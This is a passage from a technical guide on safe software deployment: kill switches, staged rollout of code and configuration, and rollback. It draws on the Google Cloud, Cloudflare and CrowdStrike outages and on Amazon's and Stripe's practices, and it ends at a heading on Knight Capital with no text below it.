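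Operators should measure how long a kill switch takes to reach every server. A server may fetch new rules only once a minute, and a long job, such as an AI agent's run, may read the flag only when it starts. Operators also need to know who may use the switch without approval. If the engineer on duty has to find a manager at 3 AM, turning off the feature may take half an hour even if the switch itself works in five seconds.

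The law requires kill switches in financial trading. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the rules for investment firms, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the rest. The rule covers only unexecuted orders because a kill switch can't reverse a completed trade.

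Finally, the team has to test the switch regularly. In 2016, Google's engineers tried to end a YouTube outage with a risky procedure for shedding load, but the procedure caused a cascading failure. Walcer and colleagues conclude that engineers should test recovery tools before they need them. Cloudflare drilled its emergency procedures with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

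Google's June 2025 outage involved a new feature that had a kill switch but no flag for releasing it gradually. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report. Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the sender has permission and is within its quota (usage limit). Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database, but Google copies policy changes worldwide almost instantly.

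On 29 May, Google added code for further quota checks to Service Control, installing it region by region. The fault did not show up during the rollout because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one in that time. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, such a change was made, which Google's preliminary report attributes to "an invalid automated quota update". The new policy contained blank fields, and within seconds every region had a copy. The code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

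Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They then began preparing the "red button", an emergency switch that Google had built in with the new code to turn off the faulty part. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the incident began, and Google does not explain why preparing it took about 15 minutes. It had reached every region within 40 minutes of the start.

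The switch stopped the crashes but did not end the outage. In larger regions such as Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Programs can avoid this with randomised exponential backoff, in which each waits a random time before trying again and roughly doubles the maximum wait after every failure. Spreading 6,000 requests over a minute instead of one second, for example, would reduce the load to 100 requests a second. Service Control had no backoff, so engineers had to limit the restarts by hand and redirect some traffic to other databases. Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

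According to Google's preliminary report (2025), the outage lasted three hours in total, and all regions except Iowa had recovered by 12:48 PM, more than an hour after the switch reached them. The outage affected Gmail, Google Drive, Google Meet and dozens of cloud products, but servers that customers had already rented kept running. The failure also took down Google's status page, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

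Google's report states that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. Engineers would have turned the new checks on region by region and project by project, starting with Google's internal projects. They would likely have found the fault only if they had also tried a policy of the new kind while the flag was on for those projects. If the flag had been turned on everywhere before anyone wrote such a policy, the code would still have been untested on 12 June. Even so, if the flag had been on in only one region when the blank fields arrived, only that region would have crashed.

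Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes it as odd that the change had a red button but no feature flag, since engineers elsewhere usually build red buttons out of flags. Google promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, and to copy global data in steps. It also promised that Service Control would "fail open", which means letting requests through when a check breaks. When a quota check fails open, some customers briefly exceed their limits. Letting requests through without checking permissions would be far more dangerous, so quota checks need to be able to fail open without permission checks doing the same.

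### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Six months later, a kill switch itself caused an outage. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory while it checks for attacks, and the engineers wanted to raise the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually.

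During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off. For this second change they used a kill switch, which ran on Cloudflare's global configuration system and reached every server within seconds. The switch had worked in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure for it.

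However, they had never used the kill switch on an "execute" rule, which runs a further set of rules. Most firewall rules block, log or skip a request, but the test tool depended on an execute rule. The kill switch correctly made the servers skip it. A later step then tried to record the results of the further rules and stopped with an error because the object meant to hold them didn't exist. The bug had been in the code for years but did no harm until an execute rule was switched off.

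The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The fault affected only customers who were both on an older version of Cloudflare's software and using its standard set of firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Almost all requests to their sites failed.

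The damage, roughly estimated as share times severity times duration, was 0.28 × 1 × 25, or about seven minutes of total failure. If the engineers had sent the switch to 1% of the servers first and taken just as long to react, it would have been about four seconds. They had sent the urgent security change through the slow, careful system, but used the fast one to turn off a test tool that wasn't hurting anyone, so the speed gained them nothing. Cloudflare was already reviewing the fast system after its outage of 18 November, and has since made it possible to release such switches gradually.

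### Switching off is itself a change

Turning off a flag makes a program run different code, which may be less tested than the code it replaces. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes an example from a few weeks before the Service Control outage. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change mistakenly turned off a flag that controlled how virtual servers report their state. The checks that should have forced a gradual rollout did not run. Discounted servers that Google was trying to reclaim got stuck while shutting down, and the backlog slowed the creation of new servers in two regions. The disruption lasted eight hours and 42 minutes. Restoring the old configuration took 26 minutes, but engineers did not start until more than six hours after the first alert.

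The code behind the "off" side of a flag also goes out of date. If the shop's new checkout has been live for six months, the old page may not support a payment method added since. Switching back would then replace one fault with another. The team can keep 1% of customers on the old page to keep it working, or delete the flag and stop relying on it for rollback.

When a switch-off isn't urgent, it should go through the same stages as any other change. In an emergency, a team has to weigh the delay against the risk that the switch makes things worse. Suppose a fault is failing 20% of all requests, and the team considers trying the switch on 1% of servers for one minute before using it everywhere. The extra minute adds the equivalent of about 0.2 minutes of total failure. If the switch has a bug like Cloudflare's and everything fails for 25 minutes, that adds the equivalent of 0.8 × 25 = 20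 minutes. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a bug is more than about 1%, provided that a minute is long enough to reveal it. A team can reasonably skip the trial if it tested the same switch on the same kind of target last week, or if its service is already completely down, because the switch can hardly make that worse.

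## Content and configuration sent everywhere at once: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Cloudflare's faulty kill switch reached every server within a minute because the company released code in stages but sent configuration everywhere at once. The security company CrowdStrike followed the same practice until 19 July 2024, when one bad file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

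### CrowdStrike's two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on their computers to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updates the sensor in two ways.

CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on new versions of the program, then releases them in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can also keep any of their computers one or two versions behind the latest. For example, a bank could try the newest version on ten office computers while keeping its cash machines two versions behind.

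The other kind of update is detection content, files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sends these several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Before the outage, an automated checker called the Content Validator examined each file, and then the file went to all customers at once. Staying behind on sensor program updates gave no protection, because the bad file affected version 7.11, which had been available since February, and everything newer.

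Outside testing did not cover later content either. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each new Windows sensor goes through a Microsoft certification programme, but the tests use the content files current at the time.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. A template defined the fields that a detection rule could examine, and each rule gave a pattern for every field. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor collected the values for those fields and compared them with the patterns.

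The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because all 12 automated test cases, and the four rules that CrowdStrike released between 5 March and 24 April, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator approved that rule because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor. When Windows next notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st value and instead read the memory just past the end of its list. It treated the contents of that memory as the address of a piece of text. The code checked only for an empty address, so it didn't catch this one, which was invalid but not empty.

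When an ordinary program reads an invalid memory address, Windows can close the program and keep running. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe everything and block malicious programs. An invalid read in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike cited the success of the earlier rules as one reason for releasing the new ones. But none of the four earlier releases used the 21st field, so they provided no evidence about this fault. Even for similar rules, four clean releases would be weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of about one in two.

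### Seventy-eight minutes, then ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were offline for those 78 minutes never received it. Mac and Linux computers don't use this file, so they kept working.

Withdrawing the file did little to help computers that already had it. The sensor stores content files on disk, and its kernel component loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early. A crashed computer would therefore restart, load the same file and usually crash again before it could download the corrected one. In most cases somebody had to start the computer in a limited mode that doesn't load the sensor, then delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often had to find its recovery key first. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than two million hours of work.

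The file was available for little more than an hour, but undoing its effects took ten days. By 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete.

### Losses and lawsuits

Among US airlines, Delta suffered most. It cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimates that the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, though Gizmodo reports that it also saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The US government investigated the disruption at Delta and has since closed the case (iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

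CrowdStrike has reported $196 million in expenses of its own related to the outage, about two fifths of Delta's claimed net loss. *Commitments and Contingencies*, from CrowdStrike's annual report of March 2026, lists $60 million in the first financial year and $118 million in the second, after insurance. Its next quarterly report added $18 million.

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike, filed in Georgia in October 2024, is the most relevant to staged rollouts because it alleges that CrowdStrike released the update "without staged deployments". In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue much of the case, including a claim of gross negligence (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). The judge relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The ruling does not establish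 negligence, because at that stage a court only decides whether the allegations would be sufficient if proved. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta and Georgia law both cap the damages, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports. Its lawyer expects Delta to receive a few million dollars at most, according to the news site 2LT. CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

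Most other plaintiffs have lost. A federal court dismissed a class action by stranded passengers because US airline deregulation law overrides such claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in a one-word decision, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), and the passengers then asked the full court to review it (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026). Investors who accused CrowdStrike of misleading them also lost, and their time to appeal has run out. In March and April 2026, courts dismissed the remaining shareholder suits against the company's directors and officers.

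Other disputes concern who pays for the disruption. Delta's passengers are suing the airline, and in January 2026 a judge revived some of their claims (Caulder (2026), *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). United Airlines is suing Homesite, one of its insurers, for a $5 million share of its outage losses, and argues that all its other insurers paid (Insurance Business (2026), *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*). Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, and alleges that United would be paid twice (Romero (2026), *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

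### Six findings and their fixes

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published on 6 August 2024, lists six findings.

| Finding | Fix |
|---|---|
| The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | Automatic check, in use from 27 July |
| The sensor did not check that a value existed before reading it | Check added on 25 July, and the sensor corrected to supply all 21 values |
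| Tests always had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests with a real pattern in every field |
| The Content Validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values | Check against the number actually supplied, due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike tested a sample rule for each template, but not every later rule | Tests of every new rule before release |
| Rules went out without stages | A canary, then successively larger groups with a bake time after each |

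Any of the first five fixes would have prevented the crash. The sixth, staged deployment, would only have limited its spread, but it also works against faults that nobody has thought to test for. CrowdStrike's software now gathers data from each group before a rule goes to the next, and engineers can roll the rule back if they detect a problem.

The sixth fix lets customers choose when and where they receive new content, as they already could with the sensor program. They can also subscribe to notes describing each update. CrowdStrike hired two outside security companies to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its process from development to deployment.

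### What an hour's canary would have cost

CrowdStrike had a good reason to send content quickly, because attackers keep changing their methods and a new rule protects customers only once it reaches them. The 19 July rules targeted named pipes in tools that attackers were already using to control computers they had broken into.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new rules for another hour, but the sensor's existing rules and built-in detection models would have kept working. If CrowdStrike had started with only its own computers, as it did for new sensor versions, no customer would have been affected.

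The wait would clearly have been worthwhile for this update, but a policy of waiting would have applied to every update, and nearly all of them were harmless. Suppose the company had sent three updates a day for ten years, about 11,000 in all, and one of them caused a failure on this scale. Waiting an hour each time would then be worthwhile if the average wait did less harm than crashing about 770 computers (8.5 million divided by 11,000).

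Skipping the canary would be justified only if the average update prevented that much harm in its first hour. A single ransomware attack can easily do more harm, but the average update seems unlikely to prevent so much so soon, because many updates concern techniques that few attackers are using yet, and some only collect information. When an attack is already spreading quickly, CrowdStrike could cut the wait to ten minutes. That would probably still have been long enough to catch the faulty file on 19 July, because ordinary Windows programs use named pipes all the time and the computers would have crashed soon after receiving it.

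The wait would also have needed an automatic stop, because CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. If it had reacted no faster to a failing canary, and the rollout had continued automatically after an hour, the file would have gone to everyone 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it.

Crashed computers may be unable to report errors, but they disappear from the count of sensors online. CrowdStrike used that count to measure its recovery and could also have used it to evaluate a canary release.

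### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, a file generated by Cloudflare's own software took down much of the company's network. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day.

Cloudflare scores every request to indicate whether it comes from a person or an automated program (a bot), and customers can use the score to block bots. A machine learning model calculates this score from a list of characteristics called features. A database query generated a new copy of the list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each copy to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

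At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database to improve security. The query retrieved the columns of a table without specifying the database. The new permissions also gave it access to the underlying copy of the table, so it returned many columns twice. The list normally had about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the 200 for which the software that handles customers' traffic had reserved memory. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled.) The software could not handle a list over the limit, so it stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' sites saw an error page.

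The engineers were applying the permissions change to one part of the database at a time. This did not limit the damage, because every server received the new list whichever part of the database had produced it. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query sometimes ran on a part with the new permissions and sometimes on one without, so good and bad lists alternated and the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

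Cloudflare's post-mortem gives two times for the first failures, 11:20 and 11:28, while ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, puts them at about 11:30. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the software from producing new lists. They then distributed an older, correct list by hand and restarted the traffic software, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

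Diagnosis therefore took about two of the three hours. If Cloudflare had sent each list to a few servers first, errors would have appeared only on servers with a bad list, which would have pointed to the cause within minutes.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which gave every request a score of zero instead of failing visibly. As a result, sites that block bots turned away many real visitors. A canary that counted only errors would have missed this fault. To catch it, the canary would also have had to compare scores from servers with the new list against scores from servers with the old one.

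The outage also prevented many customers from working around it. Logging in to Cloudflare's control panel requires a check by Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots. Turnstile had failed too, so customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts slowed the control panel again until about 15:30.

### Why data needs the same stages as code

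Data can determine which parts of a program run, although engineers often consider data and configuration safer to change than code. CrowdStrike's first review correctly states that its content file "is not code or a kernel driver", but the file triggered a fault in code that had been on customers' computers for almost five months. That code had passed its own staged rollout because no rule used the 21st field at the time. The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 happened in a similar way. In both cases, the code got its first real test when new data was sent everywhere at once.

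The same stages should therefore apply to any file or setting that a live program reads, including files that other software generates. Suppose the shop produces a new price list every night. It could load the list on two servers first and compare their error rate and average order value with those of two servers that still have yesterday's list. A list with every price in cents instead of dollars might cause no errors, but the average order value would show the problem after a few purchases. The shop would need to check the canary orders before charging anyone, since reloading the old list would not refund customers.

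The stages can be much shorter for data that changes often. Cloudflare replaced its list every five minutes, so it could not wait an hour between stages, but it could send each new list to 1% of its servers for one minute and then to the rest. Its bot detection would be a minute out of date, but a list that crashed the software would take down 1% of the servers instead of all of them.

Checks in the receiving program also help, because they work even if nothing stops the rollout. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to check its own generated files as strictly as it checks data from users. A separate checker can be built on the same wrong assumption as the data, as CrowdStrike's Content Validator was. Loading the file into the program that will use it is a better test.

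### Cloudflare's repair programme

Cloudflare adopted the rule in a company-wide programme called Code Orange: Fail Small. It published the plan in December 2025, after its second outage in three weeks, and finished the work in spring 2026, slightly after its end-of-March target.

The main new tool is Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually. If the service's health worsens at any stage, Snapstone automatically restores the previous configuration. The package can contain a data file, like the one that failed in November, or a single switch, like the one in December. Cloudflare says that teams could release configuration in stages before Snapstone, but each team had to do a lot of work to set this up, so many changes went out without it. Gradual release is now the default for configuration that affects customers' traffic.

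Cloudflare already used the same approach for its software. The company requires each service's team to define in advance which metrics indicate success or failure, how the rollout should proceed and what to do if it fails. Some services need longer waits, while others have stricter error limits that produce more false alarms.

When a program receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no earlier file, the program either fails open, as bot detection does, or blocks traffic, depending on which does less harm. An old file is usually much better than an outage, but the bot scores will slowly become less accurate, so engineers still need an alert when a program rejects a file. This method also can't detect a file that is readable but wrong, such as one that leads to a score of zero for everyone, and catching that requires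 comparing results during the rollout.

The programme also covered emergency access. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed for the repair. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes around those systems, and the routes gave access to only a few of the tools. Cloudflare has since made the backup logins more widely available, and engineers practised using them in the drill on 7 April 2026. A separate communications team practised writing customer updates, which it now sends at fixed intervals during an outage even if there is no news.

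To keep the same mistakes from returning, Cloudflare wrote a set of engineering rules called the Codex. One rule allows `.unwrap()`, a command that stops a program when an operation fails, only in tests and build scripts. This command turned the oversized list into an outage. AI reviewers check all new code against the Codex and flag violations for a person to examine. Cloudflare argues that the rules would have stopped the code behind both outages before release. That is probably true, but the company wrote the rules with those outages in mind, so it is weak evidence that they will prevent a different kind of failure.

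Some configuration still goes out quickly. Cloudflare says it releases its internal changes gradually "in most cases". In December 2025, customers' new security rules and internet address records were reaching 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and the published account of Snapstone does not mention slowing these down. Customers have good reasons to want that speed, such as blocking an attacker. But the Azure outage of October 2025 began with a valid customer configuration, so a customer's settings can trigger a hidden bug just as a company's own can. If that happened at Cloudflare, protection would depend on programs continuing to run on their old settings and on the separation between groups of customers.

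## Preparing a change so that it can be rolled back

Cloudflare's Snapstone restores the previous configuration when a service's health worsens, and many deployment tools can do the same with code. But the old version may no longer work if the new one has stored data or sent messages that the old one can't read. Engineers have to deal with this before the release, because afterwards the unreadable data already exist.

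### Why the old version may stop working

In an article for AWS, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri writes that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change of protocol, meaning the format or timing that programs rely on when they exchange or store data. Suppose a new version of the shop's program compresses each order before storing it. If the engineers restore the old version, it will fail on every compressed order. Errors will probably start earlier, during the rollout, because all the servers share one database and those still on the old version will read orders written by the updated ones.

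A canary can miss this fault, because the canary servers can read both kinds of order and only the control group starts to fail.

A protocol change that looks trivial can break connections between old and new versions. In Pokkunuri's example, two servers send each other a signal (a "heartbeat") every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives nothing in that time. A programmer changes the period to ten seconds by editing one number. During the rollout, servers on the old version receive nothing from the updated ones for five seconds and disconnect from them.

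Backward compatibility means that new software can read what older software wrote. Forward compatibility means that old software can cope with what newer software writes. An upgrade needs backward compatibility and a rollback needs forward compatibility. A staged rollout needs both, because the two versions run side by side. (Pokkunuri uses "backwards compatible" more broadly, for any version that a team can roll back without errors or lost functions.)

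*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems. About two thirds arose because two versions interpreted data in incompatible ways. Of these, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved messages between machines. In HDFS, a file storage system, developers added a new storage type in the middle of a numbered list. This raised every later type's number by one, so the old and new versions used the same numbers for different types.

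The study covers upgrades rather than rollbacks, and it may miss cases that users solved by returning to the old version and never reported. Still, if the old and new versions handle stored data in incompatible ways, either an upgrade or a rollback can cause problems.

### Amazon's two-phase method

Amazon splits such a change into two deployments, each of which it can roll back. Pokkunuri's example is a service that stores data as XML and needs to switch to JSON. These are two text formats for the same information, and an order in the shop might look like this:

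```
XML:   <order><id>1001</id><total>25.00</total></order>
JSON:  {"order": {"id": 1001, "total": 25.00}}
```

In the first phase, Prepare, the team installs a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. In the second phase, Activate, it installs a version that writes JSON. The table also includes the eventual clean-up, when the team removes the code for reading XML.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to roll back to |
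|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original | XML | XML | |
| 2: Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Version 1 |
| 3: Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Version 2 only |
| 4: clean-up | JSON | JSON | Version 3 only |

Rolling back from version 2 to version 1 is safe because no JSON orders exist yet. If version 3 is faulty, the team can return to version 2, which can read the JSON orders that version 3 has already written. But returning to version 1 is unsafe once a single server has written a JSON order, even if the rest of the rollout never happens.

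The same method works for the heartbeat. In the first phase, every server starts waiting ten seconds for a signal but still sends one every five. In the second, the servers start sending one every ten seconds.

A team could also control the second phase with a feature flag, so that it can stop writing JSON within seconds if something goes wrong. The flag's default should be XML, which every server can read until the clean-up.

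### Precautions between the phases

The team first has to confirm that every server has version 2. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. If the shop's tool accepts 38 out of 40, two servers may still be on version 1 when the second phase begins, and they will fail on every JSON order. When Pokkunuri coordinated a protocol change across DynamoDB's many services, he checked every server at the end of each phase. The check should also cover machines switched off for repair and the saved copy from which new servers start, because either can bring version 1 back.

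Amazon then waits, usually for a few days, to make sure it won't need version 1 again. It helps to put no other changes in version 2. If that version also contained a new search page with a slow memory leak, the team might discover the leak only after activating JSON, when it could no longer return to version 1.

Before the clean-up, the team has to rewrite every remaining XML order as JSON, a process called backfilling. A service may need a special tool for this, because customers keep creating and changing orders in the meantime. The clean-up rules out a direct return to version 2, which would write XML that the remaining version 4 servers couldn't read.

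### Formats that tolerate change

Some changes don't need two phases if the programmers have planned for them. Amazon typically designs its software to accept fields it doesn't recognise and, where feasible, to keep them when saving a record. Suppose the shop's new version adds a gift message to each order. A customer then corrects the delivery address, and a server on the old version handles the request. The gift message is lost if that server drops unknown fields, whereas keeping them lets both versions safely work on the same order. The programmers must therefore build this behaviour into the old version before they release the new one.

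New fields should also be optional. In another HDFS case, Zhang and colleagues found that a new required field caused errors during upgrades because machines on the old version didn't send it.

Amazon stores a format version number with the data so that a program can determine how to read each record. The number helps only if every version gives it the same meaning. HDFS developers once raised an old release's format number from 19 to 31. Later software treated any number above 24 as a sign that a file could be compressed in a certain way, and failed to read the old release's uncompressed files.

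### Upgrading and downgrading on purpose

Because such conflicts are hard to spot in code, Amazon tests for them. Its DynamoDB team runs upgrade and downgrade tests before every deployment, having learned that a system after a rollback may differ from the system before the upgrade. *Deploying large scale distributed systems* (2022) describes the procedure, which requires both versions and a group of servers configured exactly like production:

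1. Upgrade one server and run functional tests, which check that the service does what its users ask of it.
2. Upgrade the other servers and repeat the tests.
3. Roll back one server and repeat the tests.
4. Roll back the others and run the tests a final time.

Steps 1 and 3 test the two versions side by side, and step 4 tests whether the old version works with data the new one stored. So the shop's tests should create orders while the new version is running, then look them up, change them and refund them after the rollback. A direct change from version 1 to version 3 would fail this test, but each of the two phases would pass.

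Pokkunuri describes two tests at Amazon that missed faults because the old and new versions never ran together. In one, each service in the test environment had only a single server. In the other, engineers saved time by updating all the servers at once. Amazon now tests with several servers per service and the same deployment settings as in production. It pauses when about half of the servers are updated, and makes each stage long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once.

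If several services have to change, the service that reads a new format goes first in an upgrade and last in a rollback. For example, if the shop's checkout sends orders to its warehouse program, engineers should upgrade the warehouse program first and roll it back last.

These tests can be small and simple. Zhang and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce any of the 123 failures, and that nearly 90% of the failures didn't depend on timing. More than 80% appeared between consecutive major or minor versions, so a team can catch most of them without testing every pair. Yet 63% of the bugs with known dates were found only after release.

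### Automatic rollback

Once a team has tested its rollback, it can have software trigger rollbacks automatically. AWS's *Implement automatic rollbacks for failed deployments* recommends setting alarms, for both the whole service and individual machines, on failed requests, response time, errors in logs, and use of processor, memory and disk. On ECS, Amazon's service for running packaged programs, a team can choose which alarms trigger a rollback. According to *How to Set Up Blue/Green ECS Deploys With CodeDeploy*, it can also turn on a "circuit breaker", which stops a deployment if new copies of the program repeatedly fail to start or fail their health checks.

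A longer bake time catches slower faults but also raises the chance of an unrelated alarm. If an unrelated alarm goes off about once a week, the chance of one going off is 0.6% during a one-hour bake time and about 7% during a 12-hour bake time.

AWS advises rolling back before anyone knows whether the deployment caused the problem. Suppose 20% of the shop's requests are failing and engineers need 30 minutes to find the cause. If the deployment is responsible, waiting for the diagnosis uses as much of the error budget as six minutes of total failure, which is 14% of the monthly budget under a 99.9% objective. Rolling back usually only delays the release if the cause turns out to be something else.

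The main exception is an overload, because a rolling rollback can take a third of the servers out of service at a time, which could bring a slow site down. Turning off a flag or switching traffic back to an idle set of servers avoids this. If the control group has the same errors as the canary, the new version is probably not the cause, unless it has damaged data that both groups share.

Automated rollback can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose the shop's card company has a fault that comes and goes. An alarm triggers a rollback, the fault clears, and the pipeline installs the same version again, then rolls it back when the fault returns. Each round restarts servers and runs old and new versions at the same time. Blocking deployments during an alarm, as AWS recommends, reduces this risk. The pipeline would be safer still if it rejected a version it had rolled back until a person approved it,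 and if it alerted a person when the alarm continued after a rollback instead of trying ever older versions.

A fault may come from a change made several releases ago, so AWS recommends letting developers choose which earlier release to roll back to. After the JSON change, however, the deployment tool should block version 1, because an engineer under pressure may not remember that this version can't read the new orders.

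### Stripe's 1,100 rollbacks

The payments company Stripe (2023) reported in its annual letter that it had deployed its core payments interfaces 5,978 times in 2022. Its software automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%, or about three a day) because they failed the company's acceptance criteria. Stripe also reported availability consistently above 99.999%. If that held all year, its failures were equivalent to at most about five minutes of complete outage, so the rolled-back deployments can have caused an average of no more than about 0.3 seconds each.

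Stripe doesn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, as paddo also points out. Suppose its checks caught every bad version. If they also rejected 3% of the harmless ones, about 150 of the 1,100 rollbacks were unnecessary; at 12%, about 665 were. The letter also omits how many bad versions passed the checks. The figures show that a company can roll back very often and remain reliable, but other teams can't use them to choose a target rollback rate.

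A year later, Stripe was checking each rollout against 55,000 metrics, according to *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter*. When the system detects an anomaly, it redirects traffic from the machines with the new code to machines that still have the old version. Stripe previously asked engineers to watch charts during a deployment. *Inside Stripe's Engineering Culture* (Orosz, 2024) reports that the company now trusts automatic monitoring more, partly because software can proceed slowly, while an engineer may be impatient to start the next task.

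### Rolling back or rolling forward

Rolling forward means repairing a bad change with a further change. Rolling back is usually the better first step if the old version worked well until the deployment and can read the current data, because the team has already tested the old code and nobody has to understand the fault first. If a fault makes 20% of requests fail, a ten-minute rollback limits the damage to the equivalent of two minutes of total failure. If the team instead takes an hour to write, test and release a repair, the damage is equivalent to 12 minutes of total failure, and the repair may contain a new mistake.

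Rolling forward makes more sense when the old version would fail on new data or reopen a security flaw that attackers are using. It may also be better when the fault is much older than the latest release, since going back far enough would remove weeks of other work. Mobile apps can only be rolled forward, as paddo notes, because a company can't recall a version that people have installed. AWS suggests that a team may prefer to wait for a corrected release if the fault appears in only one environment, such as a single region.

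A team can also combine the two. If version 3 of the shop's program has a faulty JSON writer but also contains an urgent tax correction, engineers can build a new version that keeps the correction and writes XML again.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask these questions about a proposed change:

1. Does it alter anything that another program or version reads, including stored records, messages, time limits and the meaning of existing values?
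2. Can the old version read and save what the new one writes without losing any of it? The author should be able to show a test result.
3. If it can't, has the author split the change into two phases and kept unrelated work out of the first?
4. How will the team confirm that every server has completed the first phase, and how long will it wait before starting the second?
5. What is the oldest safe version to return to after each step, and does the deployment tool block anything older?
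6. Did the upgrade and downgrade test run both versions at once, and did the old version then handle data from the new one?
7. Which alarms start a rollback, how long do they stay active, and has the team seen them trigger one?
8. What stops the pipeline from installing a rejected version again, and who gets the alert if the rollback doesn't help?
9. What will remain after a rollback, such as sent emails, card charges or a changed database structure, and who will repair it?
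10. If rollback is impossible, has the team tested a way to roll forward, and how few users can it expose first?

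## Why rollbacks fail in real outages

Stripe's software rolled back about three deployments a day in 2022 with almost no effect on customers. Published post-mortems make rollback look much less reliable, because companies write them after big outages and rarely after a rollback that worked. If a company attempts 1,000 rollbacks in a year and ten fail, the failure rate is 1%. If it publishes reports on five of those failures, someone who reads only the reports will see rollback fail every time.

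The reports are therefore good evidence of how rollbacks fail, but not of how often. Companies also choose what to disclose, and those that publish in detail are mostly large technology firms. A team that wants to know its own failure rate has to log every rollback, including routine ones, with the time it started, the time the service recovered and whether the rollback fixed it. The log also has to cover many rollbacks because, by the rule of three, 30 without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

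### Knight Capital: removing the good code

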